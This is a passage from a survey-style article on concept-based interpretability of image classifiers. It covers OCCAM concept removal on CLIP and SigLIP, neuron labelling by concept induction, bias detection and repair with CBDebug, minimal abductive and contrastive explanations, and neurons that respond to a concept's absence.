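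Yang and Wang measure faithfulness by the average distance d between test photographs and the attributes in the tree. It improved from −0.82 to −1.33 for the same network. This is weak evidence, because the refinement directly minimises that distance, as they acknowledge. A short distance also shows only that the network represents a photograph and an attribute in similar ways. When a network mistook a white shark for a killer whale, LVX returned "fins", which both animals have, and "wide tail flukes", which suggests a reason for the mistake. To test that reason, someone would have to edit the tail and see whether the prediction changes. LVX makes no such edits, and it needs the network's features, which black-box access does not provide.

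### Labels from a hierarchy of two million classes

*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia to label individual neurons, the units of a network that each produce one activation value. The network, a version of ResNet-50, sorts photographs from ADE20k into ten kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" and "street", with about 86% accuracy. The paper examines the 64 neurons in a layer near the output.

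The method, concept induction, comes from formal logic. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative ones and a knowledge base, and searches for a description that fits all the positives and none of the negatives. For each neuron, P contains the photographs that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and N those that reach at most 20%. If no description is perfect, the program ranks the candidates by coverage:

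coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that do not fit) / (all examples)

A description that fits 95 of 100 positives and 3 of 100 negatives has a coverage of (95 + 97) / 200 = 0.96. The program gets the contents of each photograph from human annotations, which it links to Wikipedia classes whose names are spelled exactly the same.

For neuron 1, the best description was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Dalal and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis and test it on new images. They downloaded 233 images of crosswalks and used 186 of them for a first check. Of these, 88.7% activated the neuron, above the 80% required to confirm a label. Of the remaining 47 images, 91.5% activated it, compared with 28.9% of images of other things.

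They confirmed labels for 20 neurons. In the final test, 19 of them responded significantly more strongly to the labelled concept than to others. The exception was a neuron labelled "building", which activated for 81% of building pictures and 73% of other pictures.

A neuron can show a significant difference without being specific to its label. The label "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways, passed the test even though its neuron responded to 85% of pictures retrieved for other labels, compared with 98% of those retrieved for its own. Groups of neurons were more selective. The four neurons that responded to skyscrapers were all active together in 81% of skyscraper pictures and 13% of others.

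Dalal and colleagues compared the labels from concept induction with those from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in the same photographs. They consider concept induction the best of the three because it produced the largest number of distinct confirmed labels.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
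| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

GPT-4 found acceptable labels for more neurons, but many of the labels were broad, such as "living room" and "street scene", and nearly repeated the network's own classes. The better result depends on whether the user wants to describe as many neurons as possible or each one precisely.

People did not find the logical descriptions easier to understand. In a related experiment, 265 participants compared explanations of how two sets of photographs differ. They preferred human-written explanations to those from concept induction in 83% of comparisons, and preferred GPT-4's explanations to those from concept induction in 63%.

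A large hierarchy does not remove the synonym problem either. Dalal and colleagues list "road and car" and "road and automobile" separately for the same neuron, and 49% of unrelated pictures activated it in the first case and 41% in the second. The neuron is the same, so the difference comes from the pictures the two searches returned.

### In what sense do these methods induce an ontology?

OCCAM mostly fills in an ontology whose structure Russo and colleagues chose in advance. They specified the four kinds of entity and the relations between them, and Gemma supplies the concept names without any information about the classifier. They write that the ontology is "not externally imposed" but emerges from the measured effects, which is true of the numbers but not of the structure or the names. A thousand more photographs would add thousands of entries to the graph but no new kind of relation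 or rule.

To induce structure in a stronger sense, OCCAM would have to turn its averages into statements, for example by adding "tram depends on rails" whenever the average drop across at least 20 pictures is above 0.20. A reasoner could then compare these statements across classifiers. But every threshold hides exceptions, and the current design avoids this by letting the person who writes the query decide what counts as dependence.

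Concept induction produces new formal statements, such as the description "road and car" for a neuron, but it takes its hierarchy from Wikipedia. LVX changes the hierarchy, so the trees for two networks can have different branches. Neither method measures whether a class score depends on a concept. An active "crosswalk" neuron doesn't show that the "street" score would fall without the crosswalk. OCCAM tests this by removing the crosswalk and recording the new score.

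The approaches could complement each other if OCCAM linked its concept names to an existing hierarchy. A query could then collect "macaw", "parrot" and "tropical bird" under "bird" and count each photograph once. "Plumage" would stay separate, because feathers are part of a bird and not a kind of bird. The graph would also need a part-whole relation to connect "plumage" to "bird".

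## Comparing classifiers and looking for biases

A query can show that the "tram" score falls by 0.35 on average when the rails disappear, but not whether the classifier is biased. It makes sense to speak of a bias when three conditions hold:

- The concept is not part of what the label means.
- Its effect recurs across many pictures.
- Relying on it would cause errors on pictures from somewhere else.

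### Why a score cannot settle the matter

Removing a concept from enough pictures can show that its effect recurs. The other two conditions need a person's judgement, and rails are a difficult case. A tram by definition runs on rails, so an archivist could count them as part of the label's meaning, but people still recognise a tram when snow covers the tracks. The harm also depends on where someone uses the classifier. Relying on rails may improve accuracy in a city where only trams run on them, but the same classifier might label buses as trams in a city where buses share the tracks.

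*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* presents SAIA as a way to reveal such dependencies and leaves practitioners to decide whether they are harmful. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* sorts explanations into plausible and implausible ones, but it used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to determine which concepts were relevant. The sorting therefore depends on that model's output as well as on the measurements.

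People can also disagree about which concepts are misleading. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science students to mark the misleading concepts in classifiers that tell waterbirds from landbirds. Two students examined each classifier. Their agreement averaged 97.9% when the concepts were shown as image patches, but 51.4% when they were shown as words.

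A classifier's mistakes offer some evidence about which concepts mislead it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for concepts that would have to become more active to correct a missed example of a class and less active to correct an image wrongly assigned to that class. This requires gradients and correct labels. The method recovered the known misleading cue on Waterbirds, but on CelebA its findings only partly matched the dataset's gender labels. It also depends on errors in the available images, so it could miss a cue that causes errors only after deployment.

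### Removing three concepts from CLIP and SigLIP

Russo and colleagues used OCCAM to compare four versions of CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model. CLIP and SigLIP both score how well a picture matches a text. A user can turn them into classifiers without further training by writing a short description of each class and choosing the one that best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification.

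Russo and colleagues first corrected each concept's importance for the size of its mask, so that concepts would not rank highly just because they cover much of the picture. Their main text gives no formula, but one simple correction would divide the percentage drop by the percentage of the picture that the mask covers. In the invented macaw photograph, the beak would then score 10/2 = 5 and overtake the bird, which would score 97.5/30 = 3.25. Subtracting the effect of a random patch of equal size left the bird far ahead, so the ranking can depend on the correction used.

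They then combined the results over many pictures and took the three most influential concepts for each classifier. From each picture they removed the least influential of the three, then the two least influential, and finally all three. The table shows the share of pictures that each model classified correctly.

| Concepts removed | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | SigLIP |
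|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| One | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Two | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Russo and colleagues conclude that OCCAM identifies regions that support the predictions. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost two thirds of its accuracy after the first removal, so at least two thirds of the pictures it had classified correctly must have contained the removed concept. Hardly any concept is that common across many different classes, so the concepts were probably ranked separately for each class. The three concepts may then have included the class object, which could explain much of the drop.

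The main text also reports no control that inpaints one, two and three random regions of the same sizes in the same pictures. If CLIP ViT-B/16 still scored 0.60 after one random removal, most of its fall to 0.23 would be due to the chosen concept, whereas a score of 0.30 would mean that most of the fall comes from removing any region of that size. The steady decline with each removal does not distinguish these cases, because accuracy would probably decline with random regions too.

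### Does SigLIP use more distributed evidence?

SigLIP kept the highest accuracy at every stage. Russo and colleagues suggest that its decisions depend less on a few important regions and may draw on evidence spread more widely across the image.

If that were so, the first removal should have damaged SigLIP clearly less than the others. But SigLIP kept 37% of its original accuracy after one removal, almost the same as the 33% to 35% that the CLIP models kept. By the third removal the gap had widened, with SigLIP keeping 18% and the CLIP models 10% to 13%.

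This pattern could also arise because SigLIP is less affected by inpainting, or because OCCAM removed less from the pictures SigLIP received. Each model had its own top three concepts, so the models did not necessarily lose the same parts of a picture. OCCAM can give every classifier the same edited pictures, an advantage this test did not use. Differences between classifiers then cannot come from differences in the editing, though one classifier may still be more sensitive to artefacts.

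A fairer comparison would remove the same regions for all five models, also remove random regions, and go beyond three concepts. If SigLIP lost no more accuracy than CLIP when random regions were removed, and clearly less when the chosen ones were, the claim would have better support.

### Hair, smiling faces and youth

Russo and colleagues illustrate the comparison with the class "volleyball". Blonde or dark hair was among the influential concepts for all the models. Smiling faces were also influential for CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, and youth was influential for SigLIP.

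None of these is part of what "volleyball" means, and relying on them could cause errors on pictures of older players, players with covered hair or a ball lying on a beach. The example is a good reason to investigate, but it does not yet show that the models respond to age or facial expression.

The concept names may not match what the masks cover. If SAM 3 outlined a whole player when asked for "youth", the drop shows that SigLIP uses the presence of a player, regardless of age. Removing a "smiling face" removes the whole face, so the drop may have nothing to do with the smile. The correction for size might favour hair and faces because they are smaller than whole people. Painting over a player's hair or face with LaMa may also make the player look strange enough to lower the score.

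Changing one property while keeping the person in the image would distinguish between these explanations. An image editor could make the players older or give them a neutral expression, as in the tests by Zablocki and colleagues. If the "volleyball" score stayed the same, "youth" and "smiling" would be the wrong names for whatever OCCAM removed.

### Planting a bias and counting false alarms

Nobody knows what CLIP really uses to recognise volleyball, so nobody can mark OCCAM's answer right or wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias themselves, as the developers of OCTET did with the left lane. For OCCAM, a full test could proceed as follows:

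1. Add a false cue, such as a yellow sticker, to most of the training pictures of one class and train several classifiers.
2. Train a second group of classifiers on the same pictures without stickers.
3. Add and remove stickers on new pictures to check which classifiers actually respond to them.
4. Give all the classifiers to an analyst who does not know about the sticker, together with pictures in which it still accompanies the class.
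5. Count a hit when the analyst reports the sticker for a classifier that uses it, and a false alarm when the analyst reports it for one that does not.

Detections and false alarms both matter because biased classifiers may be rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 classifiers have a certain bias, and a method detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags 4 classifiers correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so only about 30% of the classifiers it flags have the bias.

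Russo and colleagues describe no planted-bias test in their main text, but other researchers have run parts of one. To test SAIA, its developers built 130 models with known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. This makes the dependency certain, which it never is in a network trained on biased pictures. When GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency, it chose SAIA's over those of three simpler methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons for strong dependencies. That is only a moderate lead, since equally good methods would each win 50%. All 130 models have a dependency, so the benchmark does not measure how often SAIA would report one in a model that has none.

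*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests a method closer to OCCAM, in that it hides concepts and needs only black-box access. The experiment added a block, coloured by class, to 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the training pictures, and trained a separate classifier at each level. The average size of the method's concept scores rose with the share of pictures that had a block (correlation 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff). TCAV's scores showed no significant relationship with that share.

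This shows that the scores respond to a change in what the classifier learned. But they are averages over a fixed list of 26 or 103 concepts, and a high correlation does not mean a user could name the coloured block from them. The direction is also puzzling, because a classifier that can use the block should rely less on the real concepts.

To count how many planted cues a method finds, researchers need a rule for when a description matches a cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes possible shortcuts in words and confirms them by intervening on images. In one run, it found the known shortcuts in two of five datasets under a strict rule and in four of five under a lenient one. Part of the difference came from plurals, since the strict rule did not count "watermarks" or "animals" as matches. A test of OCCAM would face the same problem, because Gemma names concepts freely. Researchers should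 therefore set the matching rule before they see the results.

An experiment in *ICON decomposition* (2026) shows why the test needs clean classifiers. The experiment added an artificial microscope lens to a chosen share of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset. When the audit pictures contained the lens, two common ways of finding concepts in a network's activations, probes and concept activation vectors, flagged it even in models that had never learned to use it. ICON, which also works on the activations, correctly gave the lens an importance near zero in those models. Removing the lens from the picture should avoid this false alarm, because a classifier that ignores the lens should keep its score unless the inpainting disturbs it.

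*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for classifiers that take a picture and a text together. Its method, CMA, flags an input when the classifier relies on the picture or the text to an unusual degree. At one threshold, it flagged every input with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised the rate for text cues to 81.0%, but also flagged 4.4% of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. However, CMA compares each input with a reference group, so if the same cue affected most of that group, relying on it could look normal.

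### Removals in multimodal models

Researchers have also begun to use concept removal to study models that answer questions about pictures or drive cars. These studies include some controls that OCCAM's comparison lacks.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models recognise objects by their usual surroundings. They used GPT-4 to suggest items that often appear with an object, and a detector to rank real photographs by how clearly they showed each item. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of COCO photographs with the most influential item and in 67.6% of those without it. The two groups contain different photographs, so the objects may also have been harder to see in the second. Choosing whichever of up to 32 suggested items gave the largest gap also exaggerates the gap, although they compared their results with a random baseline.

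They then removed the object itself by dropping its image tokens and asked the model whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL wrongly answered yes for 35.3% of the COCO pictures with the companion and 15.1% of those without it. For a black picture, the rate was 5.5%. The surroundings thus seem to make the wrong answer more likely, but the missing tokens also leave a gap in the shape of the object, which might reveal what was removed. Hosseini and colleagues point out that such pictures are unlike those the models normally receive.

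*What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one at a time from street scenes to study models that turn camera images into driving decisions. It argues that realistic inpainting lets a user attribute changes in the output to the missing object. Russo and colleagues make the same assumption, which needs testing for each inpainter. The project also maintains a second editing pipeline that uses LaMa, so it could check whether the two pipelines' results agree.

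*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct control. Its image editor processes each picture a second time with the instruction to preserve everything. If the model's answer changes as much as it does after a removal, the editing itself caused the change. The study also distinguishes between removing objects that matter to the question and removing objects that should not matter. For the volleyball class, a user could compare removing the ball with removing a parked car in the background.

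According to *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, models rely more than people do on how large and central an object is, and this held with a second inpainter. Large objects may therefore have a real influence, and correcting for size in such comparisons could remove some of it along with the artefacts.

### From a finding to a repair

If an analyst decides that a dependency is a bias, the developer may want to remove it from the model. Concept bottleneck models seem well suited to this, because they calculate their predictions from named concepts. One part of the model, φ, turns a picture x into a score for each concept. A second part, h, computes the class from these scores alone:

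prediction = h(φ(x))

The second part is usually a weighted sum in which many weights are zero. Suppose "hooked beak" has a weight of 2 for the class "waterbird" and "beach" has a weight of 1.5. A picture that scores 0.2 for "hooked beak" and 0.9 for "beach" then gets 2 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.75 for the class. A developer who considers the beach misleading can set its weight to zero, which removes the concept from the model without changing the picture and lowers the total to 0.4.

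Enouen and Galhotra explain why deletion may not be enough. Other concepts, such as "sea", can carry the same information. The model may also not have learned to use the birds themselves, leaving little useful evidence once the beach is gone.

Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the deletion. It uses the scores of the deleted concepts to find training pictures in which the bias is visible, and gives each picture a weight. To calculate the weights, it makes a copy of the data with shuffled class labels, which breaks the link between label and background. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a record comes from the shuffled copy. The weight is

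u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds appear on water and 45 of 50 landbirds on land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations of bird and background has about 25 pictures. A waterbird on water then has η = 25/(25 + 45) ≈ 0.36 and a weight of 0.56, while a waterbird on land has η = 25/(25 + 5) ≈ 0.83 and a weight of 5. With these weights, every combination counts as much as 25 pictures, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

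CBDebug also mixes images of the deleted concepts into pictures with low weights. For instance, it might add a patch of bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water without changing the label.

The six students marked concepts in PIP-Net models, whose concepts are image patches, and Post-hoc CBM models, whose concepts are words. The datasets were Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of class and setting where the model is least accurate.

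| Model and dataset | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that Post-hoc CBM did worse because it uses only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. Ordinary retraining achieved little in three of the four cases. On Waterbirds, the retrained Post-hoc CBM started using new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the deleted ones.

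CBDebug did better than these alternatives in every row. Its largest gain, 26 percentage points, is also the least certain, because results varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without the added images reached 55.6% in that case, so the images did not always help.

Enouen and Galhotra also let GPT-3.5-turbo choose the concepts to delete from Post-hoc CBM. On CelebA, CBDebug then raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. The language model's instructions defined a concept as misleading if it is not a physical attribute of the object and may only accompany the label. Under this definition, the red paint of a city's trams would not count as misleading, although a classifier that relied on it would fail in a city with green trams.

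Some biases are harder to remove by deleting concepts. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recognises 200 activities, such as frying. They measured bias amplification, which is how much better a person's gender can be inferred from the model's predictions than from equally accurate predictions with random errors. Deleting concepts linked to gender and retraining the model did not make it fairer. Setting 46 to 50 of these concepts to zero in the trained model reduced bias amplification by only 0.3% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by about 0.6%.

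Tong and colleagues attribute this to information leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond what the concepts' names suggest. When they trained the model to predict gender, its most useful concepts included "necktie" and "blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". Deleting the obvious concepts therefore leaves many others that reveal gender. Training the model against a second network that predicts gender from the model's output worked better. Combined with a limit on the number of active concepts, this gave a bias amplification of 6.29%, compared with 8.68% for an ordinary network trained on the same image features.

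According to both studies, deleting a concept and then retraining as usual is unreliable, because the model can recover the bias through other concepts. CBDebug's reweighting counters this by breaking the link between the concept and the label in the training data. It might work less well for gender, because so many concepts reveal it.

All these repairs require control over the model and its training data, so an outsider who finds a bias with OCCAM can only report it. The developer would not necessarily need a concept bottleneck model, because the weights depend only on the labels and on how strongly each training picture shows the concept. For a tram classifier, the developer could use SAM 3 to record which training pictures contain rails, then reweight the pictures and retrain an ordinary network. Neither study tried this. After retraining, the developer could repeat the removals to check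 whether the "tram" score still depends on the rails, and use real photographs of trams in snow to check whether the repair helps outside edited pictures.

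## Concepts that act together and concepts that act by being absent

Suppose a developer has repaired a tram classifier that relied on rails. She checks the repair by removing the rails from some new pictures, and the "tram" score does not change. The classifier may now ignore rails, or it may use overhead wires when rails are missing, and the wires were still in the pictures. Removing one concept at a time cannot distinguish these two cases.

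### Two cues, four pictures

This invented table shows how three classifiers might score one photograph of a tram, depending on which of two cues remain in it.

| Cues left in the picture | "Tram" score if either cue is enough | "Tram" score if it takes both cues | "Tram" score if each cue adds its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails and wire | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rails only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wire only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
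| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing both cues causes a loss of 0.8 for every classifier. Removing one cue at a time gives each cue a contribution score of 0 for the first classifier, 0.8 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The first classifier therefore seems to use neither cue, although it depends on them completely. For the second, the two contribution scores add up to 1.6, twice the loss from removing both cues.

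Shapley values, which Sun and colleagues used to score regions, give each cue 0.4 for all three classifiers. They divide the total correctly but hide how the cues work together. The interaction between the cues shows this directly:

interaction = f(both) − f(rails only) − f(wire only) + f(neither)

Here f is the "tram" score. The interaction is −0.8 for the first classifier, 0.8 for the second and 0 for the third. A negative value means that one cue can replace the other, and a positive value means that each cue has more effect when the other is present. Measuring the interaction takes only one extra picture, with both cues removed. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, so a user would need 45 edited pictures in addition to the ten single removals. Removing pairs can still miss an effect, for example in a photograph of three trams, where removing any two leaves one.

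Russo and colleagues removed up to three concepts together when they compared CLIP with SigLIP, but they chose those concepts by individual importance. Two interchangeable cues that each had a contribution score of 0 would not have made the top three.

### Minimal sets of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* describes a systematic search for combinations that decide a prediction. It defines two kinds of explanation:

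- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when everything else is erased.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction when everything else stays.

A picture can have many explanations of each kind, and some may contain more concepts than others. If the first two invented classifiers predict "tram" at 0.9 and something else at 0.1, their explanations mirror each other. The classifier in the third row needs the vehicle and at least one of the two cues.

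| Rule for predicting "tram" | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rails or wire | {rails}, {wire} | {rails, wire} |
| Rails and wire | {rails, wire} | {rails}, {wire} |
| Vehicle, and rails or wire | {vehicle, rails}, {vehicle, wire} | {vehicle}, {rails, wire} |

Every abductive set in a row shares at least one concept with every contrastive set in that row. If an abductive set shared no concept with a contrastive one, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. The abductive sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one concept from every contrastive set, and the reverse also holds. Because of this relationship, called duality, someone who has the complete list of one kind can work out the other without running the classifier again.

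### Three ways to search

The simplest of the paper's three algorithms, NaiveEnum, tests single concepts first, then pairs, then larger sets. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. The researchers stopped at pairs because the number of sets grows too quickly with their size.

XpEnum uses the duality to choose which concepts to test. Suppose it has found that erasing {vehicle} changes the prediction, and so does erasing {rails, wire}. An abductive set must contain something from both, so the next candidate might be {vehicle, rails}. The algorithm erases every other concept and checks the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the algorithm drops concepts from the candidate one at a time until it can't drop any more without changing the prediction. If the prediction changes, the erased concepts must include a new contrastive set, and the algorithm shrinks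 the set of erased concepts instead. Each round adds one explanation, either abductive or contrastive.

XpSatEnum looks for explanations that many pictures share. It collects the explanations that another algorithm has found for a group of pictures and tests each one on the rest of the group. This finds some of the explanations that a search with a time limit misses.

### The assumption behind a cheap check

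Unlike the description above, the strict definition of an abductive explanation requires the prediction to hold whichever of the other concepts are present. With ten of 300 concepts in the set, that would mean checking 2²⁹⁰ combinations.

The algorithms avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that if a picture keeps its original prediction after some concepts are erased, restoring any of them will not change that prediction. The algorithms then only need to check the case where all the other concepts are erased. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph violates the same assumption for pixels, because restoring a few pixels changed the prediction from "ladybug" to a newt.

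The researchers tested the assumption by adding one to ten random concepts back to sets that had preserved the prediction. Across eight groups of pictures, between 52.5% and 99.1% of the enlarged sets still preserved it. The researchers conclude that the assumption holds in the great majority of cases, but that is too strong for the group with the lowest share, satellite pictures of rivers that a network had labelled as crops. Many of the "sufficient" sets in that group preserve the prediction only when nearly all other concepts are absent.

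The paper proves that contrastive explanations do not need monotonicity, as long as the search has ruled out every smaller subset of the explanation. NaiveEnum can do this because it checks smaller sets first. XpEnum drops one concept at a time, so without monotonicity it may stop at a set of three concepts even though one of them would have been enough alone.

### Erasing a concept inside the network

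Like the test by Teneggi and Sulam, the method works on the network's activations and can take its concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder. It leaves the picture unchanged. Each vector is the average of the encodings of many captions, such as "a photo of a forest". A linear map carries the activations into CLIP's space, where the method erases the concept, and a second map carries the result back to the network's head, the final part that makes the prediction. The method can't be used with only black-box access because it has to read and change the network's activations.

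Concept vectors overlap, so erasing one can weaken another. Suppose "forest" has the vector (1, 0), "grass" has (0.6, 0.8), and a picture has (2, 1). The picture's dot product with each concept is 2. Subtracting the forest component leaves (0, 1), which also lowers the dot product with "grass" to 0.8. The researchers' own method, Ortho, finds the smallest change that makes the dot product with "forest" zero and keeps the one with "grass" at 2, which gives (0, 2.5). They compare it with two older methods, SPLiCE and LEACE. SPLiCE rewrites the vector as a mixture of a few concepts and deletes one of them. LEACE learns a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

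Mapping a network's representation into CLIP's space and back can itself change what the network represents, even when nothing is erased. For one set of pictures, the measured strength of "horns" in VGG19, an older convolutional network, fell from 0.99 to 0.44. In ResNet18, it fell less, from 0.77 to 0.65.

### From one picture to a group

The researchers tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten types of land. The vocabularies contained 150 to 300 common words. The researchers grouped pictures by how the network labelled them, such as "cars that the network labels correctly" or "deer that it labels as cars", and counted how many pictures in each group each explanation applied to. The histogram of these counts is the explanation for the group.

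A single picture often had dozens or hundreds of explanations, so the researchers looked for a few that together cover the whole group of pictures. They picked the most common explanation first, then whichever added the most new pictures. For example, if the first explanation covers 70 of 100 pictures, they would next pick one that covers 30 pictures, 25 of them new, over one that covers 60, only 15 of them new. In each of the four groups in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered every picture for at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than longer ones.

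These figures leave out the pictures that the method could not explain. The researchers kept a picture only if erasing the whole vocabulary changed the classifier's prediction. With a vocabulary of 150 words, at least 75% of RIVAL-10 pictures met this condition for CLIP, whichever erasure method the researchers used.

Some of the results are easy to believe. When ResNet18 failed to recognise a truck, erasing the concept "van" changed the wrong label in 65% of cases, and erasing "taxi" changed it in 55%. When VGG19 mistook deer for cars, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the label every time. In both examples, the new label could still be wrong.

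Other results suggest that the concept names do not match what the network uses. For CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops. These pictures do not show fairies, so the vector for "fairy" must overlap with something else in them. The explanations also depend on the erasure method. For cars that ResNet18 labelled correctly, Ortho's most frequent abductive explanations were "taxi" and a negative value for "flight", while LEACE's were "civic" and a combination of "wheel" with a negative value for "barrier".

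A negative value means the picture's vector points away from the concept. Erasing the concept then raises its strength to zero. An explanation such as "not flight" therefore concerns something the picture lacks, so there is nothing in the photograph to mask.

### The same search on edited pictures

The definitions do not depend on how someone erases a concept, so a user with black-box access could run the search with a segmentation model and an inpainter. The number of queries depends on how thorough the search is. For a photograph with ten named concepts:

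| Search | Edited pictures |
|---|---|
| Single removals, as in OCCAM | 10 |
| Single removals and all pairs | 55 |
| XpEnum, if there are four explanations in total | at most 44 |
| Every combination | 1,023 |

The figure for XpEnum assumes one check per candidate and up to ten more to shrink it. Real photographs may have many more than four explanations. Even so, the classifier could handle these numbers for a single photograph. For a thousand photographs, removing concepts both singly and in pairs would take 55,000 edits, compared with 10,000 for removing them only singly.

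Image quality is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. XpEnum first tests whether the prediction stays the same when nothing is kept, which on a photograph means painting out every named thing at once. Agarwal and Nguyen found stray feathers and beaks in backgrounds repainted on this scale, and such additions could break monotonicity. Contrastive sets of one or two concepts are therefore a more realistic goal. The masks can also save some queries. If the mask for "tram" already covers the windows, removing both is the same as removing the tram alone.

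Such a search would have found the interchangeable rails and wires. It would also be more systematic than the tests by Zablocki and colleagues, who chose their combinations of concepts by hand.

### When a missing concept raises the score

All these searches start from what a picture contains. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study concepts that affect a network by not being there. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation:

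activation(picture with the concept) < activation(picture without it)

Two ingredients are enough to build such a neuron. It needs a negative weight on whatever detects the concept, and some other source that keeps the neuron active when the concept is missing. Suppose the raw output for "tram" is

2 + 3 · rails − 4 · tyres

where each cue counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if not. A tram on rails without any tyres in view gets 5. Removing the rails lowers this to 2, so a removal reveals that rails matter. The tyres also matter, because the output would fall to 1 if they appeared, but there are no tyres to remove. Gemma would not list them, and SAM 3 would have nothing to outline.

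Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a picture contained a green pixel among its red and blue ones. The output for "no green pixel" developed a positive connection to red and blue and a negative one to green. A standard heatmap for a picture without green marked only the red and blue pixels, although the answer depended on green being absent. When they computed the heatmap for the same output on a picture containing green, the green pixel appeared as evidence against "no green pixel".

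They then looked for the effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier head, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch from another photograph into a corner of each. The table gives the average activation.

| Pasted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
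| One that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches made little difference, so pasting in a square does not by itself explain the drop in the last row. The suppression was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. Suppression is therefore widespread, but not every case necessarily corresponds to something people could name, because Hesse and colleagues searched the whole validation set for the patches with the lowest activation. Such a search will find extreme patches even if they have nothing in common.

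Some channels had a clear theme. For example, one responded to features of Border collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues suggest that networks use the absence of concepts mainly to tell similar classes apart.

Suppression changes predictions much less than it changes activations. Hesse and colleagues pasted eight suppressing patches along the borders of pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. This changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers blocked every increase in activation, the suppressing patches changed only 8.2% of predictions and the random patches 3.5%. Most of the changes in the first test therefore depended on increases in activation. The patches targeted only one channel per picture,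 so the full influence of absences could be larger.

### A bias that removal can miss

A planted bias can also act through a concept's absence. Hesse and colleagues added a coloured patch to every benign picture in a training set of skin lesions and to none of the malignant ones. They tried to correct the network during training by penalising the influence that a heatmap assigns to the patch. One version penalised only the patch's influence on the "benign" output, while another also penalised its influence on the "malignant" output.

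| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant pictures only | Accuracy on those malignant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on "benign" output | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
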